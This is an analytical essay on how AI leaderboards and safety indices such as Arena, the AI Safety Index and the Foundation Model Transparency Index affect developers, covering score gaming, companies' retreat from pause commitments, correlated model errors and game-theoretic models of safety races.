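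A company can gain from luck even with models it releases openly. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and one ranked several places above the other, although their margins of error overlapped. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* explains that each copy collects its own random set of votes, so each extra copy gives the company another chance at a high rating. Suppose Harrow's model is truly 5 points worse than Linden's and each rating has a typical error of 5 points. Harrow has a 24% chance of finishing ahead of Linden if it enters one copy, and a 37% chance if it enters two.

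The proposed remedy is to ask each developer to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose Harrow ranks copy A above copy B, but A scores 1500 and B scores 1510. Both then receive 1500, so B's luck doesn't help. The study proves that any remaining gain from copies shrinks as the number of votes per comparison grows. The remedy deals with copies that score high by luck, but it can't detect a model whose style pleases voters more than its content deserves.

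### Judging one developer's rise

To judge a rise in rank, an evaluator can combine these checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Compare ratings as well as ranks. A model may move up because rivals left the list, or by an amount smaller than the margins of error.
2. Confirm that the ranked model is the one customers can use. If the developer tested private variants, ask how many, and look at votes cast after it made its choice.
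3. Give the developer's old and new models the same new questions, with enough of them to detect a gain as large as the published one.
4. Change the format. Hide the options in a multiple-choice test, or apply a correction for style to votes.
5. Choose a few neighbouring tasks before seeing any results, and check how much of the gain appears there.
6. Give rival models equal practice, if their developers allow outsiders to train them. A lead that disappears may still matter to customers who use the model as it is.
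7. Investigate copying separately. Release dates, technical reports and similar errors are evidence of where a method came from, but the earlier checks are still needed to judge what it achieved.

Suppose Harrow's coding rating has risen by 40 points since it adopted Linden's method, or by 28 after correcting for style. The ranked model is the same one Harrow sells. Its success rate is higher than its predecessor's by 12 percentage points on the public test, 10 on a set of 2,000 new Python problems, 7 on repairs in a less common language, and 6 on customers' own programs.

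Copying Linden made Harrow's model better. Most of its gain on the public test carries over to new problems, and more than half carries over to work in another language, although style accounts for part of its higher rating. If the model had gained 10 points on new Python problems but close to zero elsewhere, it would look more like the RAV4, which was better protected on the side that was tested.

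## Whether safety scores bring companies' safety practices together

Outsiders can rarely test an AI company's safety practices the way engineers can crash-test the unrated side of a car, because most of those practices aren't public. The AI Safety Index therefore grades mainly what companies disclose. A company can raise its grade by becoming more careful or by publishing more about what it already does.

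### How the institute grades a company

For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies largely from Arena's leaderboard of 11 April, so which companies received a safety grade depended partly on how well their models pleased voters. The institute used a 35-question survey and collected other evidence until 3 June. The outside experts graded only the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

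The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each of six domains, and then averages the domains. Anthropic's six grades in 2026 were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. As numbers these average 2.55, a little below its published score of 2.66, because the institute appears to round every score down to the nearest letter. This rounding can make small changes look large. OpenAI went from C+ to C when its score fell by 0.03, and Meta reached D+ with 1.32 when it needed 1.30. (The report's text still gives OpenAI a C+, but the C on the scorecard fits the scale.)

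Only one domain, current harms, mainly covers demonstrated results, such as safety test scores and reported incidents. The others depend heavily on policies, published research and companies' accounts of their own testing. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure and has to assume official reports are true. It doesn't grade companies' spending on protecting their models from theft, for example, because they rarely reveal it.

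One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could do both without changing any safeguards. Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI and that several reviewers share its concerns.

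### Four editions

For the first edition, in 2024, the Future of Life Institute assessed six companies on 42 indicators. According to press headlines it collected, the highest grade was a C and Meta received an F. The next table shows the scores since then. A dagger marks a company that answered the survey.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67† | 2.66† |
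| OpenAI | 2.10† | 2.31† | 2.28† |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08† | 2.01† |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32† |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62† | 1.12† | 0.88† |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23† | 1.17† | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If the index were making all the companies' safety practices more alike, their scores should have moved closer together. Among the seven companies in all three editions, the gap between the average score of the top three and that of the other four narrowed from 1.35 points in summer 2025 to 1.25 that winter, then widened to 1.49 in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) describes a "clear and growing divide" between the leaders and the rest, although the gap in overall scores had just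 narrowed slightly.

Among the three leaders, the gap in safety scores between first and third fell from 0.88 in summer 2025 to 0.65 a year later, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved while Anthropic's score hardly changed. But as with capability scores, companies with similar totals may have quite different strengths.

The companies are most alike in existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. In 2026, six of the nine received an F. The report's text says no company exceeded a C-, but the highest grade on the scorecard is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received.

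Scores can also change because the grading changes. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled within five months and then fell by more than half. Yet the company never answered the survey or published a safety framework, a document in which a company names the dangers it will watch for and the precautions it will take. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a new explanation of Chinese regulation, which may have raised the scores of DeepSeek and Z.ai. The panel's membership also changed. Reviewers did have some new conduct to reward, since DeepSeek's employees had begun to speak more openly about severe risks.

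xAI's framework provides a cleaner check. The company last updated it in August 2025, so reviewers saw the same document in both later editions. xAI's grade for safety frameworks fell from D+ to D anyway. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error, but Meta's rise of 0.22 is small beside DeepSeek's swings.

### What companies did with the advice

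Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said they had shown little or no interest at first, but more than half took part in 2026. His institute publishes the index, so he has a stake in its influence, and he didn't describe any particular discussion.

The participation figures support him only in part. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu answered in summer 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter, making five of eight companies. In 2026 Meta joined but xAI dropped out, leaving five of nine. Answering is easier than changing how a company tests its models, and it counts towards the grade.

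Meta's record is the best evidence that the index influences companies. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to answer the survey, explain its safety tests more fully and give its oversight bodies more power. By June 2026 Meta had answered the survey and published a longer framework, and reviewers found that it had carried out more internal and external tests. Its grades rose in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, but its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-.

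We would expect this pattern if Meta's paperwork and testing improved faster than the safety of its products. The fall could also be due to the two indicators the institute had added to that domain, on safety incidents and military use. One reviewer also cited a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety. Either way, the rise in Meta's overall grade is weak evidence that its products became safer.

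An earlier piece of advice comes closer to testing whether scores bring companies' practices together, because the institute gave it to several companies at once. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish a full whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". It listed this among changes that could raise future scores with "relatively modest effort". Whistleblowing accounts for three of the four governance indicators in the 2026 edition, so following the advice could help a company's score.

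Eleven months later, only Anthropic had published its policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details through the survey or in related documents, and xAI received an F for governance. Following OpenAI's example would have taken little effort and promised a better grade, so one company in four is a poor result. OpenAI itself had published its policy after journalists revealed that it restricted what former employees could say about the company, not in response to the index.

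The index also did not lead other companies to adopt two practices that set its leader apart. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only human trials on biological risk and for not training its models on users' data. These trials, which the index calls human uplift trials, compare how well people perform a potentially dangerous task with and without an AI system's help. By December Anthropic had run no such trial in its latest round of risk assessment and had started training on users' conversations by default. In 2026 the reviewers found that no company had run an uplift trial on the models being graded.

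The companies had become more alike in both respects, but only because Anthropic gave up what had made it different. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, although the reviewers lowered its grade for current harms that winter, partly because of the new data policy.

### Promises to pause

Several companies had promised in their safety frameworks to stop developing or releasing a model if their precautions were no longer adequate for its dangers. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four of them had weakened or abandoned these promises.

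| Company | Framework the reviewers graded | How the reviewers described the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.2, April 2026 | It replaced a promise to pause alone with "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | It effectively voided its earlier pause commitments |
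| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, April 2026 | It retreated from its pause commitments |

Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if the company adjusted its safety requirements, it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

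Both companies give their rivals' conduct as a reason, and neither explanation mentions the index. This is the clearest sign in the record of companies basing their safety choices on what they expect others to do. Suppose Harrow and Linden would each keep a promise to pause if the other kept it, and drop it if the other dropped it. There are then two equilibria, one where both keep the promise and one where both drop it. If Harrow learns that Linden has weakened its promise, Harrow has reason to weaken its own, even if it has learned nothing new about how dangerous its models are.

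A public index could spread that kind of news and so hasten a retreat that its publisher opposes. It probably adds little here, since companies can read each other's frameworks as soon as they appear. The dates are not evidence that the index triggered the retreat either. OpenAI's version came ten months before Anthropic's change, when only the first edition of the index existed. Faster progress in AI or pressure from investors could also have made the old promises harder for every company to keep at about the same time.

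The companies' public statements show the same dependence on one another. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI within days of each other. Google DeepMind's chief executive had also said he would support a pause. No company offered to go first, and all of the proposals required well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify.

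One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the grades hardly reflected this. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers still thought Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clearer definitions and provision for outside review, and this seems to have outweighed the dropped promise. Marking down such a retreat heavily might in theory help to sustain a shared safeguard, but a company looking only at these grades would have seen little reason to keep its promise.

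### Laws and customers as common causes

Between 2025 and 2026, five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The index gives credit for this, but new laws also require it. California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois set rules for large developers' frameworks, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act.

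The wording of the frameworks helps separate these influences. The three American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026 uses nearly the same numbers, which Anthropic calls statutory thresholds. Companies that wrote their frameworks earlier chose other limits. xAI's limit is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

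The lists of dangers follow a similar pattern. The European code requires companies to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic's compliance framework covers the same four. OpenAI's, written in April 2025, doesn't track manipulation. So where the frameworks have become more alike, they sometimes resemble the law most closely. Little of that similarity can be credited to the index, although its grading sheets do refer reviewers to the same legal provisions.

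Companies also moved in the same direction where a customer was paying. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024. Meta made an exception to its ban that November, and Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons in February 2025. On 14 July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This looks like a reward effect, since each company could gain from a contract whatever it expected its rivals to do. Their policies still differed. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department formally labelled it a supply-chain risk.

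The institute added military use to its indicators only in 2026, so earlier editions gave companies no reason to avoid military work. Future editions that include this indicator could show whether the prospect of a low grade deters companies from working for such a large customer.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French company that came last in 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that customers can run and modify the models themselves. It argues that each business can then build in the safety controls it needs. It adds that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a danger, and that open models are a check on this because outsiders can examine them.

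This objection has some merit. One indicator covers whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. If the index did make companies more alike in this respect, it would do so by discouraging downloadable models, whose overall effect on safety is disputed.

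But openness can't fully explain Mistral's score of 0.33, because a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework, describe its tests and protect whistleblowers. Mistral had no framework of its own and didn't answer the survey. The Future of Life Institute also told it to improve its poor results on safety tests. Customers may be able to add the missing protections, as Mistral says, but the index contains no evidence on how many do.

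### An index of disclosure alone

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, focuses more narrowly on how much companies disclose about the data, labour and computing power behind their models, about the models themselves, and about how people use them. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point, so a company knows exactly which disclosures will raise its score.

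In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored ten companies, which averaged 37 points. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), they used the same indicators but asked companies to report on themselves, and the 14 companies scored averaged 58 points. On average, each company released previously unpublished information relevant to about 17 indicators.

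This is better evidence of an index changing behaviour than anything in the AI Safety Index, because the researchers could identify the disclosures that companies first made during the scoring. It doesn't show that companies were responding to one another. A developer might fill in a form because researchers asked or because it wanted a good score. Disclosure also remained poor in some areas that the index scored in both years, including the copyright status of training data and the effects of models on users.

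The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked new questions about how companies acquire data, monitor their models and record their use. The average score fell to about 40. This is consistent with companies having prepared for the old questions, since changing the questions should have lowered their scores less if they had become more open in general. The fall could also reflect the addition of new companies, among them xAI, which scored 14, or a real decline in openness. The averages alone can't separate these explanations.

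To find out whether companies disclose more only on scored items, researchers could keep an unpublished list of similar questions and check companies against it in every edition, much as IIHS crash-tested the passenger side of cars.

### When a safety score measures something else

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues estimated the general capability of dozens of models from their results on ordinary benchmarks, then compared these estimates with the models' results on benchmarks meant to measure safety. On many of the safety benchmarks, more capable models tended to score higher. A developer could therefore improve its "safety" score simply by building a more capable model and present this as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

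If two companies' scores on such a test rise, the companies may only be doing what they would have done anyway. The problem affects some tests more than others, and capability doesn't guarantee a good result. In October 2025 xAI had one of the top ten models on Arena, yet the Future of Life Institute found that it did exceptionally badly on a Stanford benchmark based on government regulations and company policies.

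The institute's reviewers have since raised further doubts about the safety tests used in the grade for current harms. In 2025 one warned that the tests are narrow and that companies sometimes game them. In 2026 several noted that companies with strong results had still released products involved in serious harm. One reviewer used the term "safety-washing" more broadly, for companies that promote their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ little on the largest risks.

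*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses signalling, an idea from evolutionary game theory, to examine how anyone can tell a careful company from one that only wants to look careful. A signal separates the two only if sending it is a greater burden for careless companies than for careful ones, and if that burden outweighs what careless companies would gain.

Suppose that looking careful is worth 3 units to any company, in trust from customers and regulators. If a company loses only 1 unit by publishing a safety framework, careful and careless companies will both publish one, and the public won't be able to tell them apart. Now suppose a company can instead give outside auditors the power to block an unsafe release. A careful company loses 1 unit by doing this, because the auditors would seldom intervene, but a careless company loses 5 through delayed products, so only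 the careful company will agree to it.

An index that rewards published documents can therefore make companies look more alike even if their conduct differs as much as before. A binding promise to pause resembles the auditors' power, since a careless company would expect to lose more by it than a careful one. But a careless company gives up very little by promising to consider pausing if rivals also pause, so it can publish the same words as a careful one.

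## When acting alike does harm and when it helps

Similar behaviour can help or harm, depending on what developers converge on and what happens when they all make the same mistake. If every developer adopts a precaution that works, users are safer whichever product they choose. But users whom every developer neglects have no better product to switch to.

### When the target misses what users need

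Suppose a well-known ranking gives coding 70% of the weight, but half of all users mainly want help with writing. If only Harrow follows the ranking, those users can go to Linden. If Linden follows it too, those users get weak writing help from both.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates a whole market of this kind. Six developers compete for 51 groups of consumers over 40 rounds, while investors, a regulator and the media react to the published scores. Each developer's model has six abilities, and each of 13 benchmarks weights them differently. For every benchmark, the researchers compare a model's score with the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match what the benchmark measures. If the score is higher, it overstates how well the model serves those consumers.

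Evaluators often hide their questions to stop developers from aiming at them. In the simulation, replacing public tests with hidden ones narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The same three gaps widened in all ten runs, in which language models made the decisions for developers, investors and the regulator.

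The gaps widened because the hidden tests weighted the six abilities slightly differently. Suppose a medical test depends 65% on knowledge and 35% on reasoning, and a model has 50 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. Its score is 60.5. If the hidden version weights the two equally, the score rises to 65, although doctors who rely on the model's knowledge are no better off. Developers in the simulation were strong in reasoning because the benchmarks as a group rewarded it more than knowledge. When the researchers hid the tests but kept the weights the same, no benchmark's gap widened consistently.

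The simulation gives good reason to check what a hidden test measures, but little evidence of how developers would respond to one. In runs where fixed rules made the decisions, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same models differently. The researchers also had to invent the benchmarks' weights and estimate consumers' needs. When they counted only consumers who care most about safety, the result reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks. They present their findings as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

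### Who chooses the target

A developer can also gain by influencing which test everyone follows. In an earlier example, Harrow scored 1500 in coding and 1460 in writing, while Linden scored 1470 and 1490, so they tied at 1480 on average. If Harrow persuades the operator to give coding 70% of the weight, it leads by 1488 to 1476, though neither model has changed. Other developers may then respond to the ranking by focusing on coding, Harrow's best field, but the extra competition might make its success temporary.

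Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that control over benchmarks brings "epistemic power", meaning influence over what people accept as progress in AI. Their theory also suggests why independent evaluators may struggle to compete for this control. A question distinguishes the leading models only if its difficulty is close to their level. As models improve, evaluators need harder questions, and few experts can write them.

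The makers of a benchmark also receive only part of its value. Suppose another $100,000 of expert work would be worth $300,000 to buyers, researchers and governments together, but would earn the makers only $60,000. They won't pay for the work, and the test will gradually become less useful. A developer might pay, because it would also gain a say in what the test measures.

A theory of incentives can't show how often this happens. OpenAI's changing advice on SWE-bench shows that a developer can try to move others to a different test, but not that OpenAI did so to suit itself. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding, independent governance and a protected, regularly renewed stock of questions. They would publish an evaluator's procedures so that outsiders can check its work, but withhold its questions so that developers can't use them to prepare.

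### When faults are shared

Developers that follow the same methods may release models with the same faults. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of releasing a model with a serious fault. The faults may be independent, or all five models may have the same fault because the developers used the same flawed method.

| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty models | 0.5 | 0.5 |
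| Chance that at least one is faulty | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that most are faulty | 0.9% | 10% |
| Chance that all five are faulty | 0.001% | 10% |

All five models fail together once in 100,000 cases if their faults are independent, but once in ten if they share the same faults. Independent faults are therefore much better for a hospital that can switch to another supplier, and for a bank that puts each question to all five models and accepts the majority answer.

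But if a single faulty model could do the damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, independent faults would be worse. The chance that at least one model is faulty is 41% when faults are independent and 10% when they are shared. Developers might also lower that 10% by all adopting a method that one of them has tested thoroughly. Whether people should worry about shared faults therefore depends on whether one working model is enough to protect them or one faulty model is enough to harm them.

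Customers can create a similar problem by all choosing the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied this theoretically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker, yet leave society worse off than separate, less accurate evaluators would.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is excellent, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own interviewers rank the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. An AI system does better, ranking that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

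If both firms use their interviewers, the first firm hires the excellent candidate 60% of the time. When it fails, the second firm's interviewers independently judge the two remaining candidates and pick the excellent one 70% of the time. One of the firms therefore gets the excellent candidate in 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of cases. If both use the AI system, they hire the top two names on the same list, which include the excellent candidate in only 85% of cases.

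Each firm does better with the AI system, whichever method its rival uses. If the rival uses the system, a firm gets the excellent candidate 42.5% of the time with the system and 40.5% with its interviewers. If the rival uses interviewers, the figures are 50.5% and 44%. Both firms therefore adopt the system, and each gets the excellent candidate 42.5% of the time, down from 44% when both used interviewers.

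The loss in this example is small, and it may be small in real markets too. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare lost in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there, though it leaves open whether this holds in other models. Applicants may even gain on average, although those whom every firm rejects are worse off. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Peng and Garg that firms will fill about the same number of jobs with or without monoculture, and that applicants whom every firm likes can choose where to work.

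### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

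Random guessing is a poor comparison, however, because some wrong answers tempt everyone and some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each model scores 70%, so we might expect them to fail together on 9% of questions. They will actually fail together on 13%, because their failures are concentrated among the hard questions.

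In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) allowed for this by estimating how difficult each answer option was. Most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models that had seemed strongly alike were slightly less alike than chance would predict.

But this correction can hide real monoculture, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every developer used the same faulty textbook in training, all their models would fail the same questions, and those questions would look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by starting with only OpenAI's models, which seemed to make unrelated mistakes. As they added other companies' models to the calculation, similarities among OpenAI's models appeared. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the models share faults or merely find the same questions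 hard.

Researchers can estimate question difficulty from a different group of models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models acting as judges, which picked the better of two answers. Leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they coincide. This was about as high as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges. The correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for difficulty using judges with freely available weights. These results make it less likely that difficulty explains all of the correlation, but the questions that are hard for the best models may differ from those that are hard for the others.

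AI models may all fail together more often than their average correlation suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.3%. A standard formula based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 0.11%. The excess remained when the researchers kept only one model from each company's family. But the finding is based on only 16 questions, and a few errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

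Other comparisons have mixed results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an event that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster a similar error. For example, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Better models also don't always share more mistakes. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error patterns of eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, while those of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12.

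None of these studies compares developers that have a public ranking with developers that don't. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three other causes: similar training text, similar use of human feedback and similar designs. The hospital loses its backup whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone who hopes to make models more varied by changing the rankings.

A ranking could reward shared faults directly if the evaluator uses a model to judge other models' answers, as some do. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves. Suppose Harrow's model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The judge marks five of its wrong answers correct because it makes the same mistakes, and it wrongly rejects two of its correct answers. The model scores 83, and would score higher if it learned more of the judge's mistakes.

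### When a ranking speeds up a race

A ranking also shows developers how close their rivals are, which may affect how careful they are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which could go faster by skimping on safety. They found that more teams and more hostility between them could make a disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that the danger also increased as teams learned more about their own and one another's capabilities.

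Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extended this model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that information can also reduce the danger. They had governments and military technology in mind, but Harrow and Linden can stand in for the two sides. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will work without a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a developer down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. A disaster harms the loser as much as the winner. If the winner's system works, the loser gets only a tenth of what the winner gets.

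Suppose that the better performer always wins and that Harrow's capability is 1. The table applies Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas to several possible rivals.

| Linden's capability | Harrow's safety if both know both capabilities | Harrow's safety if each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Public knowledge of where developers stand is dangerous when the two are close and helpful when they are far apart. If Harrow knows Linden is at 0.7, it has to cut its safety to 0.33 to stay ahead, because Linden will cut its own almost to nothing. If Harrow knows Linden is at 0.1, it can be completely safe and still win. If Harrow doesn't know where Linden is, it chooses a safety level of 0.53 wherever Linden is.

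Real races also involve luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate each side's chance of winning from the difference in performance multiplied by a number, *m*. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, and a larger *m* makes a small lead matter more. In their main example, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When *m* is lower, luck matters more, developers gain less by cutting corners, and public knowledge is safer.

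How much the chance of disaster differs between public and private knowledge depends on how widely capabilities vary. In that example, they range from 0 to 1.44. If the better performer always won, the formulas would give a 49% chance of disaster with either kind of knowledge. With a range twice as wide, they give 28% for public knowledge and 15% for private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable public figures might have slowed this race. But the public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. These cases help explain the theory but don't test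 it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations.

Today's leading AI models are close together on Arena, which is the dangerous situation in this theory. But traffic on OpenRouter has spread across more developers, so a small lead doesn't seem to win the whole market. Developers may believe the race to some future system will be more decisive. A leaderboard also shows only the models companies have chosen to enter, and a rival's unreleased model may be far ahead.

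This danger comes from the information in a ranking. Harrow couldn't learn from random numbers how close Linden was, so an uninformative ranking couldn't affect safety in this way.

### When a signal can select the safe outcome

An uninformative signal could still affect safety if developers used it to predict one another's precautions. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models when this is possible. Two developers race for a large prize, and each takes precautions either in every round or never. One that never does works *s* times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster.

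Let *s* be 1.5, and suppose the prize is so large that other income and the cost of precautions hardly matter. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round of development, so a developer earns more by reaching the prize sooner. Suppose two safe developers share the prize and earn 100 each. A safe developer whose rival is unsafe loses the race and earns nothing. If the chance of disaster is *d*, an unsafe developer expects to earn 300(1 − *d*) against a safe one, because it takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time. Two unsafe developers expect to earn 150(1 − *d*) each.

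| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 240 | 120 |
| 50% | 100 | 150 | 75 |
| 70% | 100 | 90 | 45 |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 30 |

Three thresholds follow from these payoffs.

1. Both developers do better if both are safe when 100 is more than 150(1 − *d*). This is true when *d* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 1/3.
2. Neither gains by abandoning safety alone when 100 is at least 300(1 − *d*). This is true when *d* is at least 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 2/3. Han and colleagues don't give this threshold, but it follows directly from their payoffs.
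3. If half of all developers are safe, a safe one earns 50 on average and an unsafe one 225(1 − *d*). The safe ones do better when *d* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 7/9.

Between 1/3 and 2/3, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, for example, both would rather earn 100 each than 75, but Harrow earns more by being unsafe whatever Linden does. A public signal can't sustain safety here, just as the coin toss couldn't keep Harrow out of coding when coding always paid more.

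Above 2/3, there are two equilibria. Harrow and Linden will each take precautions if confident enough that the other will, and a public signal can give them both that confidence. A widely known date for adopting a precaution might be enough, even if they learned nothing about the risks from it.

However, Harrow may need to be very confident that Linden will be safe. If the chance of disaster is 70%, Harrow will be safe only if it thinks Linden is at least 82% likely to be safe too. If the chance of disaster is 80%, that threshold falls to 43%. A signal could also lead both developers to the wrong equilibrium, where each would earn 45 instead of 100 if the chance of disaster is 70%.

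The 7/9 threshold matters if developers learn by imitation. In Han and colleagues' model, developers tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something else at random. Up to 7/9, this process favours unsafe development. A signal is therefore most useful between 2/3 and 7/9, where safety is also an equilibrium (two safe developers would have no reason to change) but imitation would probably lead an industry away from it.

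These thresholds depend on several assumptions. The model counts only harm to the developers, so "better" here means better for them. If a disaster also hurt the public, safety would be better for society even at some risks below 1/3. The model also gives a safe developer nothing when its unsafe rival has a disaster. If Harrow could instead finish the race at its normal speed and take the whole prize, it would expect 200*d* from being safe against an unsafe rival and 150(1 − *d*) from being unsafe. It would then choose safety against an unsafe rival whenever *d* was above 3/7. Above 2/3, it would choose safety whatever Linden did, and the two would no longer need a signal.

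When the risk *d* is below 2/3, developers have to change the payoffs if they want both to be safe. Han and colleagues examine safe developers that punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by refusing to work with them or reporting them to the authorities. If a safe developer can stop an unsafe rival completely, even if it has to stop too, imitation favours safety whenever *d* is above 1/3. But the same punishment could be harmful at lower risks, where faster work is better for both developers in the model.

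*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes binding pledges as a solution. Developers can promise each other to be safe, and only those that break a promise are punished. In one version, punishment cuts the promise-breaker's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the promise-breaker falls behind. In the simulations, such pledges made developers safer than punishment alone did when the risk was between 1/3 and 7/9, and left them free to work fast when the risk was low. By contrast, the several AI companies that weakened their promises to pause could do so without any such penalty.

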